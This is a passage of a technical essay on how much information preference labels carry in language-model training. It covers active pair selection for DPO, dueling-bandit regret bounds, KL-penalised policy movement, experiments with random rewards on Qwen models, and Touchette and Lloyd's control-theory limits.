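| Most uncertain win probability (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax did worse than random selection for DPO. It did slightly better for the reward model, but by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. With the two rules that select for large gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better DPO results than 60,000 labels with random selection.

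Labels on pairs with a large predicted gap often carry little information, but such pairs work anyway. The row without a judge helps explain why. The developer assumed that the large model's response was better, so no information came from ratings, yet the average DPO result was the best in the table. DPO trains directly on the two texts, and here other models had written both, so much of what the model learned must have come from the responses, as it would from demonstrations. A reward model has to score unfamiliar responses, and the fixed pairing produced much worse reward models than random selection did.

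This also helps reconcile the result with DeepMind's finding that a rule similar to InfoMax worked well. Melikidze and colleagues ran DPO directly on the pairs they had labelled. Asghari and colleagues used the labels to improve a reward model, then trained the policy partly on other pairs, such as the responses with the highest and lowest predicted reward. The pair whose label gives the most information about the rater can differ from the pair that most improves the policy, and a developer with a separate reward model can use both.

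### When random selection is good enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. The experiments used data sets of 10,000 examples, models with up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges. The active method chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied score. With the reward model Skywork as judge, a small Qwen model trained for harmlessness beat its starting version 61.5% of the time with active selection and 60.9% with random pairs. With GPT-5-mini as judge, random pairs did clearly better, with a win rate of 85.1% against 66.4% for active selection.

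Active selection made some fragile runs more stable. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained against a weak judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 12 percentage points with random selection, because some runs collapsed, and by 0.4 points with active selection. With the same judge, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 11.5 points with random selection and 0.9 with active selection, and a small Qwen model lost 5.3 points with random selection and 2.1 with active selection. In the harmlessness runs judged by Skywork or GPT-5-mini, no model lost as much as a point on average with either method.

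Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, which favours pairs whose winner the model already predicts confidently, so their experiment is evidence against that method more than against choosing by information gain. Their explanation for why random selection did well applies more widely, though. The responses come from the current policy and the prompts are varied, so a random pair is often a new and relevant question. In the one-dimensional ranking example, by contrast, every question was about the same number, so most were redundant after a few labels. Random pairs also did well for Melikidze and colleagues' reward models, achieving about four-fifths of the best rule's improvement.

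How many labels selection can save therefore depends on the problem. Most theoretical guarantees don't reflect this because they cover the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the number of labels that adapts to the problem's difficulty, and describes it as the first such bound for choosing comparisons.

Selection also takes computation. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 with random pairs. An extra three minutes is hard to justify for a label from an AI judge, but it could be worthwhile for one from a medical specialist. Bıyık and colleagues account for this trade-off when choosing questions by subtracting a penalty for asking from the information gain, with both on the same scale. They prove that the learner should stop as soon as the penalty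 exceeds the information gain for every remaining question.

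## Learning from comparisons while acting: dueling bandits

When a live chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, a poor answer is a loss for a user who came for help, though it wouldn't be for a paid rater. The learning algorithm therefore has to balance the information gained from a comparison against the quality of the answers it shows. The standard mathematical model of this problem is the dueling bandit. "Bandit" is an old word for a slot machine, whose arms represent the options, and a duel is a comparison between two of them.

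### Regret and the best option

The learner has K options and T rounds. In each round it picks two options and sees only which one wins. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) defines an option's gap as the best option's chance of beating it, minus 0.5. The regret of a round is the average gap of its two picks. Suppose the best option beats every other option 60% of the time. Comparing two inferior options then gives a regret of 0.1, comparing the best option with an inferior one gives 0.05, and comparing the best option with itself gives 0.

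That regret-free comparison also gives the learner no information. In an ordinary bandit problem, where the learner tries one option at a time and sees a score, choosing the favourite still yields information about it. In a dueling bandit, every informative comparison adds regret.

"Best" here means the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others more than half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score is always the Condorcet winner. Real preferences can be cyclic, as some of Xing's Chatbot Arena votes were. A cycle among the losing options doesn't matter, because the Condorcet winner still beats them all. But if the cycle includes every candidate for the top place, there is no Condorcet winner and the learner needs another definition of "best".

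One alternative is the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate against the others, which can differ from the Condorcet winner. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time, then A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 70% to A's 55%. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) allows preferences to change arbitrarily from round to round and measures regret against the Borda winner. It proves that the best achievable regret grows as K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies this by 100. With fixed preferences and a Condorcet winner, regret can grow as log T, which only doubles over the same range.

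### The price of ruling out an option

Komiyama and colleagues prove how many comparisons a learner needs before it can give up on an option. Their bound covers any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem with a Condorcet winner. Suppose a better option beats the doubtful one with probability μ. For large T, ruling out the doubtful option by comparing these two takes about

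ln T / d(μ, ½)

comparisons. Here d(μ, ½) is the KL divergence, in nats, between a coin that lands heads with probability μ and a fair coin:

d(μ, ½) = μ ln(2μ) + (1 − μ) ln(2(1 − μ))

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

d(μ, ½) / ln 2 = 1 + μ log2 μ + (1 − μ) log2(1 − μ) = 1 − h(μ)

This is the capacity of a label from a rater who errs with probability 1 − μ. With the numerator in bits too, the number of comparisons is

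log2 T / (1 − h(μ))

For T = 1,000,000 and μ = 0.6, the learner needs about 20 bits to rule out an option. Each comparison provides 0.029 bits, so ruling one out takes roughly 690 comparisons.

The fair coin appears in the formula because the doubtful option could be the Condorcet winner only if it won more than half of these comparisons. The learner must therefore show that the results fit a coin biased against the option better than they fit a fair one. The log T appears because a learner that wrongly drops the best option incurs regret in every remaining round, so it must keep the chance of this mistake to about 1/T. That requires odds of about T to 1, which correspond to log2 T bits of evidence.

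These bits measure evidence and shouldn't be added to the count of what the learner knows about the target. Whether one particular option is best is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most 1 bit of information. The learner collects 20 bits of evidence to reduce the chance of a wrong answer to about one in a million. With a perfect code, 690 labels of the same quality could have been enough to identify one option out of a million.

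Komiyama and colleagues also give an algorithm, RMED, that follows this logic. It keeps a running total of the evidence against each option and tests an option again only while that total exceeds the leader's by less than about log t, where t is the current round. With ten options and the win rates above, ruling out each inferior option takes about 690 comparisons, each adding 0.05 to the regret, for a total of about 34. The leading term of the regret is therefore about 310 over a million rounds, compared with a regret of 90,000 from picking pairs at random.

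Small margins make this much slower. In one of the paper's data sets, which compares six ways of ranking search results on the preprint server arXiv, the best method beat the others between 54% and 61% of the time. Over a million rounds, ruling out an inferior method takes about 570 comparisons with the best one if the best one wins 61% of the time, and 4,300 if it wins 54%.

The best option isn't always the most useful opponent. In another of the paper's examples, option 1 beats options 2, 3 and 4 only 60% of the time, but 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each 90% of the time. Comparing option 2 with option 4 adds 0.1 regret per round, twice as much as comparing it with option 1, but each result carries 0.53 bits of evidence. Because of the cycle, the learner can rule out option 2 after about 38 comparisons, with a total regret of 3.8 instead of the 34 from comparing it with option 1.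 Komiyama and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon, since the best option adds the least regret as an opponent and usually wins by a wide margin.

### Finding the best option and stopping

A developer who collects ratings before releasing a model may care only about which option is best, and not about the quality of the options that raters see on the way. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, prove a lower bound for this task. Suppose there are N options, one of which is the Condorcet winner, and the better option in every pair wins with probability ½ + g. A learner that may be wrong with probability at most δ then needs, on average, at least

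(N − 1) · kl(1 − δ, δ) / kl(½ − g, ½ + g)

comparisons, where kl is the divergence between two coins with the given chances of heads. This is of order N/g² · log(1/δ), and it holds even if the learner knows g. For g = 0.1 and δ = 5%, it comes to about 33 comparisons per losing option.

Most of the difference from 690 comes from accepting an error rate of 5% instead of one in a million. Knowing the gap also helps, because the learner then has to distinguish a 40% win rate from 60% rather than from 50%, so each comparison provides 0.117 bits of evidence instead of 0.029.

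The factor N − 1 shows how inefficient comparisons of unrelated options are. Naming the best of 1,000 options takes 10 bits, which about 340 labels could carry at 0.029 bits each, but Wang and Ding's bound requires about 33,000 labels. For each losing option, their proof uses a hypothetical case in which that option wins all the comparisons it now tends to lose. Only comparisons between that option and one that beats it can rule this case out. Each comparison does this for only one losing option, so the required comparisons add up across options. Even raters who never erred would have to make 999 comparisons, because every losing option has to lose at least once.

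Wang and Ding's method runs knockout tournaments on groups of options and comes within a factor of about log(1/g) of the bound. It works even when preferences contain cycles, because the Condorcet winner survives as long as the learner judges the winner's matches correctly. However, it can waste many labels on near-ties between losing options. In simulations with the winner's margin fixed, halving the smallest margin multiplied the average number of comparisons by about 4.6. A learner that knows a minimum for the winner's margin can avoid this by capping the length of each match.

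When margins differ, a learner may need fewer comparisons if it looks for the opponent that beats each option by the widest margin. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) separate the comparisons needed to find such an opponent from those needed to confirm the defeat. Suppose an option loses to the Condorcet winner by a margin of 0.01 but to one of 100 other options by 0.4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, testing it against the winner takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 comparisons. Searching for the strong opponent takes about 100/0.4² = 625, and confirming the defeat takes about 6 more. If twenty opponents were that strong, the search would take about 31. Saad and colleagues prove that a learner that doesn't know which opponents are strong can't, in general, avoid the search comparisons.

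Wang and Ding also consider a milder measure, weak regret, which counts regret in a round only if neither option is the best one. It suits a user who sees two answers and can use whichever is better. The learner can keep the option it currently rates best in one position and test other options in the other, so it can learn while still serving the user. With their method, expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds are played.

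### Adding ratings of single options

Some products collect both comparisons and ratings of single responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study a learner that receives one of each in every round. The single ratings are 0 or 1, like a thumbs down or thumbs up. The learner still needs about log T of evidence to rule out an option, but evidence from both sources counts towards that total. For a million rounds the total is about 20 bits, which could be ten from single ratings and ten from comparisons.

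Usually, though, the learner incurs the least regret by testing each inferior option with only one kind of feedback, either single ratings or comparisons. Suppose an option gets a thumbs up 50% of the time, the best option gets one 80% of the time, and the best option wins 60% of their comparisons. Getting twenty bits takes about 62 single ratings, each adding 0.3 to the regret, for a total of 19. Getting them from comparisons would add 34, so if both kinds of regret count equally, the learner should test this option through single ratings alone. For another option, comparisons may add less regret. Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum regret is the sum, over the inferior options, of the smaller of these two totals.

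If one type of feedback adds no regret, the DecoFusion algorithm keeps total regret constant as T grows. It tests options only with that type and uses the other only on the option it currently estimates to be best. Ordinary RLHF is close to this case when paid raters compare responses that no user will rely on.

### The information ratio

Regret and information use different units, and the information ratio connects them. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, define it for each round as

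Γ = (expected regret)² / (bits gained about which option is best)

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information. The ratio squares the regret, so a round with an expected regret of 0.1 that yields 0.02 bits has a ratio of 0.1²/0.02 = 0.5.

The bound on total regret takes three steps:

1. By definition, the regret of a round is √(Γ × bits gained).
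2. The gains over all rounds can't add up to more than H, the learner's initial uncertainty about which option is best.
3. For a given total of bits, the sum of the square roots is largest when every round yields the same amount, H/T.

If the ratio never exceeds Γ, total regret is therefore at most

√(Γ · H · T)

Russo and Van Roy apply this to Thompson sampling. In each round, the learner draws a guess about the target at random from its current beliefs and picks the option that would be best if the guess were right. For K options with rewards between 0 and 1, Lu and colleagues put the ratio at no more than 0.35K, with information measured in bits. With 1,000 options that are equally likely to be best, H is 10 bits, and regret over a million rounds is at most about 59,000. If earlier data had already reduced H to 1 bit, the limit would be about 19,000.

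Those figures are for feedback on one option at a time. Comparisons complicate the analysis. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the learner gets information only from the difference between two options but incurs regret on both. Two equally rambling answers can both annoy the user, yet the learner gets no information about length from comparing them. If the learner compares its favourite with itself while still unsure, it has some expected regret and gains no information, so its ratio is infinite.

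*Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (2021) handles this by directly minimising an approximation of the ratio. In each round, its algorithm chooses a challenger and a probability of testing it against the favourite. Otherwise, it compares the favourite with itself. As the algorithm becomes more certain of the favourite, further tests provide less information, so it can run them less often.

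### When responses share features

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,410 possible responses of 300 tokens. No learner could try them all, let alone compare each one 690 times. A bound proportional to the number of options is therefore useless for a language model, unless the learner can learn about many responses from one comparison.

The earlier example of 20 two-way preferences allows about a million combinations of features. If the learner treats these as unrelated options and raters judge each pair correctly 60% of the time, Wang and Ding's bound requires at least 34 million comparisons to find the best one with 95% confidence. If the learner knows that the rater's preference on each feature doesn't depend on the others, it can compare responses that differ in only one feature. Taking the majority of about 190 comparisons per feature keeps the chance of any mistake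 across all 20 below 5%. The total is 3,800 comparisons, only about 5.5 times the 690 needed to carry 20 bits at full capacity.

The information ratio reflects the same saving. When the expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features, Russo and Van Roy's limit depends on d instead of the number of options. With ten features, the limit for a thousand options falls from 59,000 to 5,900.

The entropy H could still be very large, since identifying one exact 300-token response can take about 4,700 bits. But an approximate target is good enough here, as it was for answer length. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that learning a "blurry" version of the target is enough for low regret. According to a formula quoted by Lu and colleagues, keeping the average shortfall within ε takes at most d · log2(1 + 1/ε) bits, where d is the number of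 features, regardless of how many responses there are. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 35 bits.

Lu and colleagues describe another way to reduce the count, by looking for a response that is good enough. If the options are statistically alike beforehand and 1% of them come within ε of the best, identifying the first such option on a list takes at most 8.1 bits, even if the list is infinitely long. The options don't need to share features, but the learner still has to try enough of them to find a good one.

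For labels on single responses, Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on the number of responses at all. In their model, the chance of a thumbs up is a logistic function of how well a response's d features match the target, and a number β sets how steep that function is. If some response matches each possible target perfectly, regret is at most

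3d · √(T · ln √(3 + 6βT/d))

With ten features, β = 5 and a million rounds, this bound is about 82,000, or 0.08 per response. Doubling β raises it by only 2%. Nearly all earlier bounds for this problem grew with e^β, which the same doubling would multiply by about 150, so the exponential dependence on β was avoidable here too.

Applying these results to a language model takes some extrapolation. The theorems assume that the learner knows the relevant features and chooses from the same options every round. A language model is given a new prompt each time, and its internal features are numerous and change during training. The broader conclusion is that the number of labels needed depends on how many distinct factors determine a rater's preferences, not on how many responses are possible. This agrees with the guarantees for KL-penalised training, which contain the logarithm of the number of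 candidate reward functions. But needing fewer labels depends on having the right features. If none of them distinguishes a correct answer from a confident falsehood, the learner will treat the two as the same option, no matter how many labels it gets.

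## How far a label can move behaviour

The one-bit ceiling limits how much a learner can find out from a label, but not how differently the model behaves afterwards.

Suppose a developer has trained two versions of a model. One answers in English 1,023 times out of 1,024 and in French otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The developer is using the English version, but has a rater compare one answer from each and then uses whichever version wrote the preferred answer. If the rater prefers the French version's answer, the policy moves by about 10 bits per response, or 10,000 bits over a thousand independent prompts, even though the label carried at most 1 bit. The move would grow without limit as each version's use of its second language approached zero.

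The label doesn't describe either version. The developer supplied both in advance, and the rater only worked the switch.

### One label per response

In best-of-n sampling, the movement has a simple formula. The reference policy writes n responses to a prompt, a rater picks the best, and the user gets that one. With n = 2, this takes exactly one binary label for each response the user gets. The formula applies when the rater follows a fixed score, no two responses tie, and no single response has a noticeable probability.

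1. Give each response a percentile u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1.
2. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹.
3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, which is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u.
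4. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n.

The divergence in nats is therefore

ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Most bits the rater's choice can carry | Movement per response, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.58 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the exact divergence can level off well below it. In the South African president example, where the two answers are equally common, the best of 64 samples is almost certainly the Ramaphosa answer. The best-of-64 policy therefore diverges from the reference policy by 1 bit, while the formula gives 4.58 bits.

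When a rater picks the better of two responses, the policy moves by 0.28 bits, less than the one bit the choice can carry, and the rater has to choose again for every response. If the developer instead trains the model to imitate the winners of a thousand such comparisons, and the model learns to do so on new prompts as well, it moves by 0.28 bits on every response it writes. Over a million responses, those thousand labels move the policy by a total of about 280,000 bits.

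### The penalty sets the distance

With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy that maximises RLHF's usual objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this π* turns the objective for any policy π into β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), averaged over prompts, which is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference policy chooses between prose and verse and writes verse once in 1,024 responses. The reward model scores verse two points higher.

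| β | Share of verse in the new policy | Distance from the reference policy, in bits per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 74% | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 10.0 |

The labels are the same in every row. The number of labels affects the policy only through the estimate of the gap. If 88 of 100 labels favour verse, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is ln(88/12), or about two points. The gap is the same if 880 of 1,000 do, and so is the policy at any given β.

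A single label can move the policy further than a hundred labels can. If the only label favours verse, a wider gap in reward scores always makes that label more probable, so no finite gap fits best. The gap then depends on when the developer stops training the reward model, or on some other limit on the scores. Without such a limit, the policy approaches pure verse whatever the value of β.

A developer can also use one label repeatedly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, model one training step as multiplying each option's old probability by exp(η · advantage) and rescaling. The advantage is the option's reward minus the average reward, and the step size η plays the same role as 1/β. If the advantages stay the same, ten steps on one label change the log odds ten times as much as one step, although the extra steps add no new information.

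### Labels that carry no information

Labels can move a policy even if they have nothing to do with the target. Suppose each label is a coin flip that either multiplies or divides the odds between two answers by 1.1. The log odds don't change on average, but individual runs drift. After 400 labels, a typical run has changed the odds by a factor of about 6.7. An answer that started with a probability of 50% then has a probability of 87% or 13%, and the policy is 0.44 bits from where it began.

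In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used coin-flip rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model from Alibaba. They used GRPO, which measures each reward against the average of its group, as Thinking Machines' training does. After 300 steps of random rewards, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards still produced gains of 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, but training changed nothing when no response got a reward.

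The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, the rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it already did so in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28%. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. By the data-processing inequality, that change alone puts the new policy at least 0.40 bits per response from the old one, which is farther than best-of-two sampling could move it. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points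 without any labels.

### Why coin flips might favour good answers

The experiments do not explain why random rewards should push a model towards code, or towards anything in particular. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations and treats the question as unresolved.

Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* how this can favour what the model already does. With a 20% limit, a token whose probability is 50% stops being reinforced at 60%, but a token at 85% is never held back because its limit would be 102%. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, they found no robust improvement, though some runs improved by chance.

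Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar dependence on the algorithm. Under random rewards, every policy has the same expected reward, so an unbiased training method should leave performance unchanged on average. RLoo and REBEL, which are nearly unbiased, left it unchanged. GRPO raised performance with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO moved the policy towards the option that was more likely at the start.

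Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards. In one dimension, random steps of size 17 typically add up to a distance of 17√t after t steps, while steady steps of size 1 add up to t, so the steady steps catch up after 289 steps.

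Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit from random rewards because fewer of the answers reinforced are wrong. A distilled Llama model trained without clipping rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. *Mirage or Method?* links such surprising results to how often the model can already solve the task in several tries. But Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't explain a rise in average accuracy. If n of a group's G responses are correct, correct rewards would give those n a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. Under the formula, random rewards reduce that total by the same amount on average, so correct answers get no net encouragement. The formula better explains why strong models fluctuate less during training.

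Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it exactly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model exactly completed any of the problems. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards gave steady gains and random rewards gave no reliable gains. The correct reward in that experiment was a graded score between 0 and 1, so it could carry more information than a binary label.

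Training with random rewards moved the model's token probabilities less, as measured by KL divergence, on MATH-500, where the score jumped, than on the fresh arithmetic, where it didn't. The size of a move in KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a score. A small move can change the score more than a large one if it brings out a memorised answer.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the retrieval of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20 of the network, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons. On a benchmark without leaked problems, accuracy rose only slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues think the model may have learned the benchmark's expected answer format. Formatting may also explain part of the headline gain, since Wu and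 colleagues found that Qwen's chat template lowered its score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained one that has been given a few worked examples.

Memorisation can't account for every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Within each comparison the responses and rewards were identical, so the difference must come from the model being trained.

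Mao and colleagues also prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness. Replacing the answer key with a different one would not change the distribution of training runs. The proof requires that nobody uses the key to choose among runs, which matters because the results vary so much. In one experiment, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while without the instruction no run exceeded 23%. A developer who tested all 32 runs and kept the best would add up to log2 32 = 5 bits about correct answers. The average gains involve no such selection, but they also varied widely, from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve mid-training checkpoints.

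### How much control an observed bit gives

Control theory offers a precise version of the question. A controller acts on a system whose state is X before the action and X′ after it. In open-loop control, the controller acts without looking at the state. In closed-loop control, its action C depends on a measurement of the state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999), measure control by the fall in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and prove that

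ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction that any open-loop action can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit the controller gathers about the state therefore allows at most one extra bit of reduction.

For example, if a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, its state has 1 bit of entropy. A controller that can press the switch or leave it alone can't reduce that entropy without looking at the lamp. With a perfect sensor, it can make sure the lamp always ends up off, so 1 bit of information removes 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information, and the lamp ends up on 10% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, the same amount the sensor provided.

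The proof is short:

1. Once the controller has settled on an action, that action works like an open-loop one applied to whatever uncertainty remains. On average, it lowers the entropy from H(X | C) to no less than H(X | C) − ΔH_open.
2. H(X | C) equals H(X) − I(X; C), by the definition of mutual information.
3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) is at least H(X) − I(X; C) − ΔH_open.

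Step 1 shows why ΔH_open has to cover every starting distribution, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2001) states explicitly. A measurement changes the controller's probability distribution over states, so an action that was useless before may be very effective afterwards. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that the theorem covers a single action. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to general convex costs.

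### Wentworth's question

John Wentworth posed the LessWrong question that dr s took up. He conjectured that each extra bit of observation allows at most one extra bit of optimisation. In his version, an agent receives a random goal G, observes O and chooses an action. The environment then turns the action and O into an outcome Y. He measures optimisation as the largest possible value of I(G; Y), which is how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses a different measure, based on improbability, which gives the switch to French 10 bits per response.

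The conjecture holds for the lamp but is false in general. An agent that can't see the lamp has no control over whether it ends up on or off, and one that can see it has 1 bit of control. For a counterexample, let the action be a number 1,000 binary digits long, and let O be a coin flip. The outcome is that number if it is even on heads or odd on tails, and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin can produce nearly any number of the right parity, which gives 999 bits of optimisation. An agent that can't see it fails half the time and gets about 500. One bit of observation therefore adds about 499 bits of optimisation, and longer numbers would add more.

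For a starker example, suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. An agent that guesses at random gets through once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that knows the password controls a million bits, or 20,000 for each bit of the password it observed.

Some limit remains, because an agent can always guess what it can't observe. If O consists of k fair coin flips, a guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the agent then does as well as if it had seen O. The outcome may not reveal whether the guess was right, which costs at most h(2⁻ᵏ) bits. Therefore

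bits with observation ≤ 2ᵏ · (bits without observation + h(2⁻ᵏ))

For one coin flip, observation can at most double the bits of optimisation and add two. This is compatible with dr s's answer of "arbitrarily many", because doubling adds more bits when there are more to begin with.

The password also doesn't violate Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose the channel lets the controller erase a million random bits. A controller that knows the password can then reduce entropy by a million bits using 50 bits of information. But ΔH_open is a maximum over all starting distributions, including those in which the password is a fixed string that an open-loop action contains. From such a start, that action also removes a million bits. The theorem's limit is therefore a million bits plus 50, which is correct but doesn't help in judging how much difference knowing the password makes.

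### The change that one bit does limit

On average, a rating can move behaviour by no more bits than the rating carries, if the move is measured from the behaviour someone would have predicted just before the label arrived. That prediction is an average over the policies that the possible labels would lead to. The average KL divergence of the actual behaviour from this prediction is the mutual information between label and behaviour, which can't exceed the label's entropy, and that is at most 1 bit for a binary label.

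In the example of the two language versions, suppose the rater is equally likely to pick English or French. Before the label, the best prediction for the next thousand responses is an even chance that nearly all will be in English or nearly all in French. After the rater picks French, the behaviour over all thousand responses together is 1 bit from that prediction, though it is about 10,000 bits from the English version. An unlikely label can move the behaviour further from the prediction. If the rater had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking French, that choice would put the behaviour about 10 bits from the prediction, but it is so rare that the average over both possible answers is only 0.011 bits.

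## Why a few bits can select a large change

It takes few bits to name a policy that the model was already fairly likely to follow. Suppose two developers have copies of the same model and want a code that gives a binary name to every policy training might produce. The best code gives a policy of probability q a name of about log2(1/q) bits, and this length is the policy's description length. Only 2^k names have k bits, so a code that gives some policies shorter names must give others longer ones. A sensible code gives the short names to behavior the model already shows some of the time.

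For example, a model works through one question in eight step by step and answers the rest at once. It also gives every eight-digit number the same probability when someone asks for the phone number of a certain shop, which happens once in a million prompts. Compare two changes to this model:

| Change | Probability q | Bits to name it | Movement over a million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work step by step | 1/8 | 3 | 3 million bits |
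| Give the shop's correct number | 1/100,000,000 | 26.6 | 26.6 bits |

The table treats the model as a mixture of habits and takes each habit's share as its probability. The first change affects seven answers in eight and takes 3 bits to name. The second takes nearly nine times as many bits, even if both developers already know which shop is meant, and hardly any user would notice it. The difference comes from pretraining, which included many worked solutions but never the phone number.

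Even a policy with a short description may be impossible to find through ratings. Description length grows with the logarithm of 1/q, but the behaviour takes an average of 1/q attempts to first appear. The step-by-step habit appears after about 8 attempts and the right phone number after about 100 million. A behaviour that takes 40 bits to describe would appear about once in a trillion attempts, so a rater would almost certainly never get the chance to reward it.

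*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with three versions of the small model Qwen2-1.5B, which produced a target sequence in 8.0%, 0.3% and 0.0% of cases before reinforcement learning. Only the first version learned the behaviour, and by the end of training it produced the sequence more than 90% of the time. The second version failed to learn it, even though a behaviour that occurs 0.3% of the time takes only 8.4 bits to specify.

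### Two tokens and a chicken

The first tokens of a language model's response can act as such names, because they can determine what kind of response follows. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, listed the 20 two-token openings that a pretrained model was most likely to use on 30 maths problems. They sampled 16 answers per problem after each opening and kept the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the selected opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay".

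Forcing every response to start with the same opening, picked from a list of 20, raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78% without changing its weights. The version of the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. Picking the opening takes at most 4.3 bits, and even those bits didn't come from outside, because the selection used no answer key.

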